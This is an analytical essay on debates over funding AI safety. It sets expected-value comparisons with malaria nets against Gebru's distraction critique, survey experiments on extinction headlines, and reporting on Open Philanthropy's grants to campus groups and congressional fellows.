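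*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a later EA Forum essay, has more examples of this kind. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and a failure hardly ever brings an airliner down, but pilots still rehearse for it and nobody thinks this is unreasonable. Astronomers look for asteroids big enough to wipe out humanity, although the chance of an impact is between one in a million and one in ten million per century. The essay proposes that nobody should dismiss a risk of one in a million or more as "Pascal's mugging".

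One reader who commented on that essay drew a distinction that partly supports Matthews. The odds for voting and asteroids rest on well-understood mechanisms and on data such as past vote counts and telescope surveys. The commenter thought that even odds of one in a trillion would be acceptable with that kind of support, and that "Pascalian" probabilities are the ones people more or less make up, which, as Matthews had complained, could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The essay's author agreed that shaky estimates deserve a discount, possibly a very large one, but wanted to apply the discount and use the result rather than discard the estimate.

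### Malaria nets and AI safety at the break-even point

Suppose that $5,000 spent on malaria nets saves one life, a round figure about twice the one Kaufman used in 2015. Then $1,000 saves 0.2 lives on average. Spending $1,000 on AI safety does as much good if the resulting reduction in the probability of extinction, multiplied by the number of lives at stake, is also 0.2. If the reduction is smaller than that, nets are the better buy.

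| Lives at stake | Reduction in risk per $1,000 that matches malaria nets |
|---|---|
| 8 billion (everyone alive now) | 2.5 × 10^-11, or 1 in 40 billion |
| 3 quadrillion (50 million more years) | about 7 × 10^-17 |
| 10^52 (Bostrom's estimate) | 2 × 10^-53 |

Alexander's method works in the last row, because any believable guess is far above 2 × 10^-53 and it hardly matters which one a donor picks. If only people now alive count, the guess matters a great deal, because even Matthews's "brilliant" donation, which reduces the risk by 10^-17, would be millions of times worse than malaria nets.

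The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill offer a more serious estimate. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, they suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If every dollar contributes equally, each $1,000 reduces the probability of catastrophe by 10^-11. Counting only people alive today, the billion dollars would save an expected 80,000 lives through AI safety, compared with 200,000 through malaria nets. The two would be equal if the chance of averting catastrophe were 1 in 40,000.

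Greaves and MacAskill offered their figure as a minimum, and the true chance may be far higher. But nobody knows how to tell a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an event that has never happened from a 1 in 40,000 chance. So for a donor who counts only people alive today, Matthews was right that the argument needs more precision than anyone has, although the probabilities are far larger than the ones he chose.

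For a donor who also cares about future people, at a reduction of 10^-11 per $1,000, the two gifts are equal if extinction would end or prevent 20 billion lives. That total includes the 8 billion people now alive and 12 billion future people, far fewer than 10^52. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, those 12 billion would be born in a little over ninety years. Carey had made a similar point in 2015. If each of the next dozen generations mattered only a tenth as much as ours, he wrote, together they would still matter more than everyone now living. Counting these future people is a much easier premise to discuss than a galaxy full of brain emulations, though some people will reject even this because they see no loss in a life that never begins.

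### Which way the money pushes

All of these calculations assume that the gift lowers the risk. Suppose $1,000 for AI research has three chances in 100 billion of preventing a catastrophe and two of causing one. The net benefit is one chance in 100 billion, the figure used above. If the two numbers are swapped, the gift does net harm, and a large future multiplies that harm just as it would have multiplied the benefit.

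None of the replies to Matthews settles this. Alexander's tornado story shows that the effect of a donation is probably much bigger than 10^-65, but a harmful effect could be just as big. The comparison with elections is also weaker here, because a volunteer who knocks on doors knows which candidate she is helping. Carey thought it would be odd if every kind of safety work, technical or political, increased the danger. That is a good reason to think some donation would help, but donors still wouldn't know which, and critics later argued that some of the best-known safety work had sped up AI development.

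Karnofsky (2012) had already expressed this worry in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, suggesting that the work of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, might increase the risk of a catastrophe.

### How far to follow expected value

Matthews assumed that an argument which obliges people to pay wizards must be wrong, but philosophers have found it hard to say where it goes wrong. Hayden Wilkinson and others defend following expected value even when the odds are tiny. The case for doing so proceeds by small steps. Saving one person for certain seems worse than a 99% chance of saving ten, which seems worse than a slightly smaller chance of saving a hundred, and so on. If each step cuts the odds by 1% and multiplies the lives by ten, about 2,300 steps lead from certainty to one chance in ten billion. Anyone who refuses that final gamble has to say which step was a mistake,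 or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Both options are awkward, and every known rule that avoids the problem has some other consequence that is about as hard to accept.

One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. According to Thorstad, the Marquis de Condorcet recommended ignoring those around 10^-5, Émile Borel those around 10^-6, and the contemporary philosopher Bradley Monton sets the limit at 5 × 10^-16. A $1,000 gift that lowers the risk by 10^-11 would exceed Monton's threshold but not Borel's. A million such gifts, which make up Greaves and MacAskill's billion dollars, would exceed Borel's as well. So the result depends on whether one judges donors individually or together. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* illustrates the same problem with pedestrians. Crossing a road once without looking carries a risk of injury of perhaps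 eight in a million, but doing it every day is a bad policy.

Another response is to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, as a cautious investor does. The EA Forum discussion *Longtermism risk and extinction* considers the conclusion that a sufficiently risk-averse donor should pay to hasten human extinction, because a long future might be a miserable one. One participant accepted this for such donors but said that people who aren't averse to risk need not. Few people would act on this conclusion, but it means that donors who abandon expected value won't necessarily return to funding malaria nets.

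Thorstad's own criticism is about the estimates. He argues that preventing extinction now has enormous value only if we assume that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which the risk of extinction is perhaps 10 to 20 percent this century but will soon fall by a factor of 10,000 or more and stay low for a million years or longer. Otherwise, if humanity escapes one catastrophe, a later one will probably destroy it. If the risk stayed at 20 percent a century, humanity could expect about four more full centuries, or some 50 billion births at today's rate. In the example above, the AI gift would then be about three times as good as malaria nets, compared with about 10^41 times as good using Bostrom's figure.

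Defenders often answer that the time of perils doesn't have to be likely. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell wrote that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit" and thinks the 1% needs an argument. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future must listen to Christmas carols forever, and says he would give it a probability below 10^-100. There are countless specific stories about the far future, and most exclude one another, so most must have tiny probabilities.

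Yetter-Chappell replied in a comment that the 1% was only an illustration. He had been correcting one of Thorstad's papers, which called the case for the time of perils "inconclusive" as if that were enough to set it aside. He is right about the logic, because an unproven claim can still dominate an expected-value calculation. But Thorstad is right that the logic doesn't establish the probability. Another commenter suggested that the two really disagreed about how likely the time of perils was, which they would have to argue from evidence.

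### How Karnofsky came round

Karnofsky matters more than most participants in this dispute because he helped decide where Open Philanthropy's money went. He had never thought the subject silly. In a 2010 post, GiveWell called the risks and potential benefits of AI enormous and regretted that so many people laughed the discussion off, but it did not think the Singularity Institute was a strong choice for donors. In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky explicitly rejected the argument that even a small chance of the institute being right justified supporting it.

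He also distrusted such arguments because any shaky calculation that promises an extraordinary return is probably wrong. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, an essay that disputes his conclusion, illustrates this idea with an imaginary invention, the metawidget. Before studying metawidgets, a donor thinks they are probably useless or mildly useful, and gives them one chance in 10,000 of being extremely valuable. A study then reports that they are extremely valuable, but studies of this kind make that mistake one time in a hundred. For every invention that deserves such a report, about a hundred others will get one by mistake. The donor should therefore stay sceptical, and should be more sceptical of more extravagant promises.

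By 2016 Karnofsky was calling AI risk an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) summarises the change for the public, and the longer document gives his reasons. In 2012 he had assumed that computer scientists ignored MIRI because they knew of strong counterarguments. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI, he began to suspect that most of them had never thought about the issue. He expected researchers to ignore or pan Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), but it got a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell agreed with its central concern. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the counterarguments he had assumed did not exist.

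He had come to think that the danger was real and that almost nobody was working on it. This was a different argument from the one he had rejected, and none of his reasons required 10^52 future people. But his evidence was weaker than his confidence might suggest. He had once taken experts' silence as a sign that MIRI was wrong, and he now took it as a sign that they had not looked into the problem. He also wrote that no academic field had the relevant expertise and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and MIRI's staff, so he was relying on the people whose case he was trying to judge. Someone with Matthews's doubts could fairly have objected to that.

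## Wired, 2022: the charge that distant risks displace present harms

Later critics compared AI safety with other work on AI, rather than with malaria nets as Matthews had. On 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Wired published an essay by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harm that AI already does. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same day, so she wrote the essay just before most people had heard of the kind of system that worried her.

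Gebru works in AI ethics, which studies problems such as biased software and intrusive surveillance. She co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020, when she refused to take her name off a paper about bias in large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. According to TIME, she says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Her essay was an opinion piece by someone who knew the industry far better than most journalists did.

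### Gebru's argument

Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, described the movement as an "overwhelmingly white male group" that had gained "alarming levels of influence". She wrote that some of the rich people who paid for AI safety research also backed companies building AI. She argued that their money was pushing researchers, in the name of safety, towards general-purpose systems, which can attempt almost any task. In her account, this led to a race to spread harmful systems, while attention and money were not going to the people AI was already hurting, such as those misjudged by biased software, those under surveillance and the badly paid workers who prepare the data.

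She was right about the donors. Musk, for instance, gave $10 million for AI safety research in 2015 and helped found OpenAI that December.

Her objection to general-purpose systems also has some merit. Engineers who build a program to caption videos can check whether the captions are right, but they can't test a chatbot as thoroughly because nobody can list everything people will ask it to do. A separate dispute is whether the movement hastened such systems or companies would have built them just as soon without it.

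Concern about future risks can displace work on present harms only if the two compete for something. A donation to a hospital for heart surgery could make eye patients wait longer if both departments share an operating theatre, even though the eye clinic's budget is unchanged. If the departments have separate theatres, the eye clinic loses nothing. In AI, the shared resource might be a foundation's grants, the careers of young researchers, or the time of journalists and officials. Gebru's charge could be true of some of these and not others.

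### The replies on the EA Forum

One post on the EA Forum accused Wired of publishing misinformation, but it did not address the charge of displacement. Even if Wired had described the movement wrongly, concern with distant risks might still have been drawing attention and money away from people harmed by AI.

A commenter on the forum objected more specifically that Gebru had inferred from AI investors' funding of safety research that the research serves their interests. The commenter was right that her claim about donors skipped a step, but offered no evidence that the research was independent, so the question stayed open. The same person thought that her earlier paper made a good case about present harms, and would not have minded if companies had withdrawn language models from public use and kept them for research. The commenter thought the best way to prove her wrong about the movement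 was to work on the problems she had raised.

Another post, written in response to Gebru's scornful tweets about the movement, urged cooperation. Its author thought that researchers who study AI and social justice ought to be the movement's natural allies. The author argued that Google's treatment of Gebru showed how much unaccountable power a few firms held, which should worry both groups. This partly answers the displacement claim, since people with a common goal needn't compete over everything. But the author didn't say who would pay for the joint work, or what members should do when they could afford only one project.

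Some members of the movement didn't want an alliance at all. When another member assured Gebru on Twitter that of course people should also work on today's harms, a forum commenter replied that this was "not at all obvious". The commenter thought critics vastly overstated those harms, and would have been very surprised if a credible cost-benefit analysis had ranked them above global poverty, factory farming or existential risk.

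This answer is franker than the conciliatory ones. A movement that ranks causes will rank some of them low, and Gebru could fairly cite the comment as evidence that some members put present AI harms there, but it doesn't show that those members took anything away from work on present harms. If a donor gives to AI safety instead of buying malaria nets, for example, research on bias loses nothing.

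### What headlines about extinction do to public concern

The charge became common in 2023, after ChatGPT had drawn wide public interest to AI. *Big bang, low bar* describes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Most people on both sides of the dispute offered no data.

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one version of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In 2024 they ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

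Each participant read five headlines with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI could cause each of several dangers, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened.

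People who read headlines about existential risk became more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Their ratings on a five-point scale rose by 0.28 in February and 0.25 in June, compared with the control group. The table shows how the same headlines affected their views of immediate harms.

| Judgement about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
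| AI can cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI can cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI can cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| They are likely | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| They are likely | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact would be large | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact would be large | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. The adjustment accounts for the number of tests, which matters here because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three of those would probably have passed an unadjusted test by luck.

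Only the 0.42-point fall in May supports the idea that distant risks distract people from present harms, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. After reading about extinction, participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, goes further. It calls the finding "rather definitive" and claims that news of existential risk seems to increase concern about immediate harms. The February result supports that claim, but none of the later increases is distinguishable from chance.

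The experiments also have limits as a test of Gebru's charge. Five headlines are little exposure, and a year of front-page stories might have a different effect. A rating scale lets people score every danger highly, whereas an official with limited time has to choose among them. A reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that the experiments don't show whether worry about bias or jobs reduces concern about extinction. Another reader, who had seen committed members of each camp dismiss the other's concerns, suspected that the finding held mainly for people with a passing interest in AI.

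Warnings about extinction may not hold the public's attention well in any case. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that messages about existential risk have not mobilised people for long. They found that concern about AI rises more in response to messages about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. If they are right, safety advocates who want public support have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

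### Research money and officials' time

Gebru's essay was mainly about who sets the research agenda, which is only loosely connected to public opinion. The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes the same distinction. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

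The evidence on funding is a handful of grants. Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. In October 2023 she complained that putting hypothetical dangers ahead of existing harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". That August, the Ford Foundation had given her organisation $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. Ford also gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years that month, up from $1 million over three years in 2021. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on present harms, though they set no timetable.

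So the most serious version of the charge, that talk of extinction deprives these groups of money, looks wrong for 2023, probably because the Ford Foundation and Open Philanthropy spend different fortunes. But interest in AI generally was rising that year, and the grants might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. The grants are also little evidence of what university departments and company laboratories chose to work on, which was Gebru's main complaint. To test that, someone would have to count the students, jobs and papers in each field over several years and estimate what those researchers would otherwise have done.

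The grants also show that the critics have interests of their own. Like many AI safety groups, the institute Gebru runs depends on philanthropy. This dependence is no better a reason to reject her argument than programmers' careers were to reject theirs.

Governments varied in how much attention they gave to present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as larger dangers, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Britain's AI Safety Summit the next month was less balanced. Of its four roundtables about risks, three covered topics related to existential risk and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms. That is a reasonable division of labour if those processes get equal attention, but the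 summit is still the best example of what the critics had in mind. Whether Congress neglected present harms became a separate dispute in 2023.

Google search data provide weak evidence against displacement. Media interest in existential risk surged in the spring of 2023, and afterwards people searched for the best-known AI ethics researchers and organisations about as often as before, or more. A contributor to the EA Forum who works in AI governance tried to separate the effect of that surge from that of general excitement about AI. For most topics, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. Interest in copyright fell slightly, and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by a similar amount. The contributor conceded that the model left out other possible causes.

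Some critics give a less direct account, in which talk of all-powerful machines excites investors and the excitement draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made people more afraid. This fits the boom of 2023, but it can't explain the race Gebru described, because she published her essay on the day ChatGPT appeared.

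### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-writes *AI Snake Oil*, a sceptical commentary on claims about AI, had once made the distraction argument. After Hoes and Gilardi published their results, he wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the feared distraction had not occurred, either in individual opinion or among the coalitions that lobby governments. Since Biden's executive order, he said, the AI safety and AI ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

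Narayanan's change of mind is more persuasive than a rebuttal from inside the movement, because he gave up a position he had defended. But it is still one observer's judgement, based on examples.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, the LessWrong post that quotes him, also makes the reverse charge, that AI ethics has made the word "safety" so unpopular with the American administration that people worried about extinction struggle to be heard. The post gives no more data for this than most critics gave for the original charge.

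Others still make the charge. In *Regulation Should Target AI's Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities*, Goodman (2026) interviewed the technology journalist Paris Marx, who blamed science fiction and delusion for distracting people from real harms.

Gebru, who won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026, has shifted her emphasis from the movement to the heads of AI companies. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of marketing unreliable products as superintelligent. She said they were lobbying to regulate themselves so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws, and called this regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to suit the firms they are meant to restrain. Two days earlier, President Trump and leading technology executives had signed voluntary safety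 standards.

This version of her argument does not depend on the public losing interest in bias, so the survey experiments do not weaken it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* likewise accepts that executives who resist regulation while offering to police themselves could distract from present harms. But the accusation is about executives, and people who ask governments to restrain the executives' companies are not helping those companies avoid oversight, even if they also talk about extinction.

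A month later, in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru told Duran (2026) that the warnings she considers self-serving include the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. But a pause would have cost the leading companies money, so the letter would be an odd way to market them. She also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had been playing up the danger because they were about to sell shares to the public, and that they were now using it as an excuse not to. If the warnings are self-serving whether or not the companies sell shares, neither choice could count against her theory.

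In the same interview, Gebru recalled asking Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. They were disagreeing about which danger was real, not about whether one distracted from the other, and the forum contributor who had studied the search data came to think this was the question to debate. Gebru says that "magical machine gods don't exist". If she is right, money spent guarding against them is wasted even if nobody else wanted it. If she is wrong and the danger is large, it would be right to move some money and attention to it, even if work on bias loses some as a result.

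## The Washington Post and Politico, 2023: money on campuses and in Congress

Timnit Gebru had accused rich donors of steering AI research. In 2023 two reporters examined what the largest of those donors, Open Philanthropy, was funding. Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post traced its money to universities in July, and Brendan Bordelon of Politico traced it to Congress in October. Both articles were news investigations, and both reporters questioned Open Philanthropy before publishing. Bordelon also reported a newer charge, that the regulation the movement wanted would protect the AI companies closest to it.

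### Student groups at Stanford and elsewhere

Tiku's article begins with Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change. In 2018 he and Steve Luby, an epidemiologist, began developing a first-year course on preventing human extinction. Edwards expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but some were more worried that an AI might destroy humanity. Open Philanthropy gave the two men more than $1.5 million to launch the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which supports student research on AI safety.

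Tiku said in the article that Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into a "pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI". AI safety groups had appeared on about twenty American and European campuses within eighteen months, and many of their leaders held a new Open Philanthropy fellowship. An undergraduate who led a group could receive up to $80,000 a year and another $14,500 towards health insurance, and the group could have a budget of up to $100,000.

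Lizka (2023) summarised the article for EA Forum readers in *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, and Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy replied beneath it. He accepted the half-billion figure as a fair total for eight years of spending on AI if it included some broader grants for effective altruism and existential risk. But he said that less than 5% of it, or under $25 million, had gone to student groups and courses. He added that the $80,000 was the rate for someone who took a gap year to organise full time in an expensive city, and that most grants were far smaller. He gave as typical one organiser's budget of about $7,500, less than a tenth of the article's maximum, which comprised about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for a retreat.

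Gertler did not dispute any of Tiku's figures. Tiku had listed think tanks, prizes and research grants among the things the money paid for, so a careful reader would not have thought that students received all of it. But she gave only the total and the maximum, and most readers would have overestimated what a campus club gets.

The student groups can matter despite their small share of the budget. Clubs cost little, and a student who chooses a career because of one may work in the field for forty years. According to Tiku, Open Philanthropy wanted young people to enter the leading AI companies and press for change from inside.

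Edwards was more troubled by how the students checked their ideas. They posted drafts on online forums and revised them in response to comments, a process like peer review but without the experts. He called it an "alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". Gabriel Mukobi, who founded Stanford's AI safety group, had written in his plan for the group that he would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", because some people considered the field disreputable. This is the most damaging detail in the article, since those professors were well qualified to find mistakes in what the students were reading. But it was one student's plan, and Tiku did not report that Open Philanthropy had asked for it.

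*University EA Groups Need Fixing*, by a former president of Columbia University's effective altruism group, makes a related criticism, arguing that retreats can be manipulative and that paying student organisers may do harm. The author knew Columbia best and knew other groups only from speaking to their organisers. Still, a student whose rent depends on running an AI safety group is less free to decide that the group's central belief is wrong.

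By 2023, developments in AI, as well as money, were drawing students in. ChatGPT had appeared the previous November. In May, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology, Mukobi heard students in the computer science building discussing AI safety. Luby came to find the arguments persuasive. Edwards still considered climate change the bigger threat but thought there should be room to study AI safety. Stanford was planning a regular course on it.

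Forum readers disagreed about whether the article was fair. Nathan Young found it "within tolerance". Jeff Kaufman thought Tiku had tried to get the facts right but had chosen unfriendly words. He objected that her passage on Holden Karnofsky's 2016 reasons for prioritizing AI also mentioned that Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law had co-founded Anthropic. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so it can't explain a decision made in 2016. It could have affected later decisions, which were Bordelon's subject.

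### How Horizon placed its fellows

Bordelon (2023) reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* on 13 October that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" in 2022. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, on whom Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied for AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that develop advanced AI.

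Horizon paid the fellows' salaries, and the host offices directed their work. According to Bordelon, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits do this on Capitol Hill as well as in federal agencies. The people he interviewed objected to the arrangement on ethical grounds but did not claim it was illegal.

Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, said that Horizon's founders had started the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up their own legal entity and pay salaries directly. He said that even then Open Philanthropy took no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Levine would not say how much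 Open Philanthropy had spent since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money it provided. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported in late 2025 that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that partly contradicted these assurances. It said the programme would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect fellows to hold any particular worldview. Being interested in a risk is different from believing in it, but a programme that advertises for people interested in catastrophes will mostly attract people who take them seriously, without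 needing to screen anyone.

The fellows' effect on legislation is harder to establish. Open Philanthropy said on its website that they would help with "drafting legislation", one of the activities the ethics experts objected to. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI. Blumenthal's would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. Bordelon showed that the fellows had access, but he did not identify a clause that any of them had written. However, advisers have the most influence on subjects a senator knows little about, and in 2023 much of Congress knew little about AI.

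Two ethics experts proposed different remedies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. That rule would also exclude many fellows from other programs, since foundations tend to fund work on subjects they care about. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for full disclosure. He compared Horizon to a hypothetical foundation that places foreign policy experts in Congress on behalf of the American Israel Public Affairs Committee.

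Skaggs's remedy is more modest and harder to reject. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter, went too far in describing the influence as covert, since Horizon named its fellows on its website and Bordelon found many of the placements there. But someone who met a Horizon fellow in a senator's office would not have learned from the institute's name who had paid to start it.

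### Marriages, board seats and investments

Stretton described the fellows as staff the AI industry was "inserting" into Congress. Horizon is not an AI company, so this description depends on counting Open Philanthropy as part of the industry. Bordelon supported that view by listing personal and financial ties.

| Person | Tie to Open Philanthropy | Tie to an AI company | Reply in Politico |
|---|---|---|---|
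| Dustin Moskovitz | Main donor, with Cari Tuna | Early investor in Anthropic | Any returns will go to philanthropy |
| Holden Karnofsky | Former chief executive, then director of AI strategy | Husband of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and former roommate of its chief executive, Dario Amodei | None |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Senior programme officer for AI governance | One of Anthropic's four board members | No financial interest in Anthropic |
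| Jason Matheny | Head of the think tank RAND, which received over $15 million in 2023 | Member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | "Financially disinterested trustee" |

The ties to OpenAI were weaker. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant in 2017, but Levine said the grant bought no shares. In 2016, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Altman therefore had a reason to want Asana to prosper, but the investment gave Moskovitz no stake in OpenAI. The two companies also shared a board member, Adam D'Angelo.

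Levine called it "misguided" to think that money motivated Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees. Moskovitz's pledge supports Levine's view, because it means that Anthropic's success would not make Moskovitz personally richer, though it would give him more to donate. But money is not the only source of bias, and Karnofsky could have thought well of Anthropic because his wife helped to run it.

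One commenter on the EA Forum, who disliked the sneering tone of much criticism of the movement, thought it reasonable to raise the investments, board seats and marriage. Open Philanthropy publishes a summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, which covers grant decisions. Such a policy may protect those decisions from conflicts of interest, but a senator would not learn from it about the ties of those who fund an adviser's salary.

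Another commenter worried about influence in the opposite direction, from the AI companies to the movement. The commenter cited Holly Elmore, a campaigner for a pause in AI development, who had written that many of the movement's institutions did not want to fund public campaigns for a pause because they feared losing influence with the companies. If she was right, the movement's ties to the companies had made it more timid about the danger it was trying to prevent. The commenter offered no grant records, and funders could also have refused because they thought a pause was a bad idea. But the worry is plausible, because a company can more easily ignore a funder that has campaigned to stop its work.

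### Who would gain from licensing

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, warned of regulatory capture. She worried that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for licensing requirements that only some companies could meet. "It concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further", she told Bordelon. OpenAI and Anthropic would be among the firms that benefited.

The argument depends on fixed costs, since large and small applicants both need lawyers, safety tests and paperwork. If these cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.5% of revenue for a company earning $1 billion and 50% for one earning $10 million. The small company might give up, leaving the large one with less competition.

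Raji's argument is about the effects of licensing and doesn't depend on its supporters' motives. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a partisan retelling in The New American, claimed that Raji thought Open Philanthropy wanted licensing because it would lock in the firms in its network. She had said nothing like this to Bordelon.

Levine replied that rules for the most powerful models would create costs "specifically for companies that already have vast resources" and give start-ups and independent researchers an advantage, because they were building less dangerous systems and would not need to comply. Bordelon wrote that many AI experts disputed this, but he quoted only one, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who said that limits on who may work on risky AI would favour today's leaders. A Forum commenter complained that this rejected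 Levine's claim without giving an argument. The complaint is fair, though Raji had given one earlier in the article.

Raji and Levine can both be right, because they had different kinds of small company in mind. A start-up that builds a tutoring app on someone else's model would need no licence, and might gain if its larger rivals had to pay for one. A start-up that wants to train a model as powerful as OpenAI's would need a licence before it had earned anything. The second kind is the one that could break up a monopoly in advanced AI, so Levine's reply doesn't remove Raji's worry.

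Some of Open Philanthropy's grantees did support licensing. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed proposal to members of a network of policy groups and said he had shared it with about forty congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND said this was because the proposal was not yet final. Matheny recommended licensing to a House committee. Paul Scharre, a think-tank researcher whose work Open Philanthropy had funded in 2020, also recommended it, though Bordelon did not say where. RAND said its funders had no influence over its conclusions.

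The companies were divided over licensing. Altman had urged Congress to license AI developers, but in June 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, tweeted that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". If licensing had been a scheme to enrich Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to Open Philanthropy, it would have been odd for Clark to oppose it in public.

In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, published at the end of 2023, Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, told Politico that many effective altruists are not eager to reduce concentration in the industry. They think "fewer players who are more carefully watched" would be safer. This motive fits the evidence better than greed does, and it makes the dispute one about policy. A government can inspect three companies more easily than three hundred, but each of the three would have more power, including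 over the government.

The same article lists other policies that the movement and its allies wanted. Regulatory capture could explain support for restrictions on publishing the details of AI models, since these would suit companies that keep theirs secret, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. It can't explain support for a pause on giant AI experiments, which would hurt both companies.

### What Congress heard about

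The critics Bordelon quoted also thought talk of extinction was drawing Congress's attention away from other problems. Venkatasubramanian feared lawmakers would give AI one burst of attention and then move on. Levine's colleague Gertler had already rejected the general charge in July, in the thread Lizka started. He wrote that nobody thinks concern about large rises in sea level distracts from today's bad weather. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to AI safety, because cutting carbon emissions helps with both climate problems, whereas testing whether a chatbot can help design a virus does nothing about a biased hiring program. Gertler claimed only that some of the same safeguards might work for both current and future AI problems.

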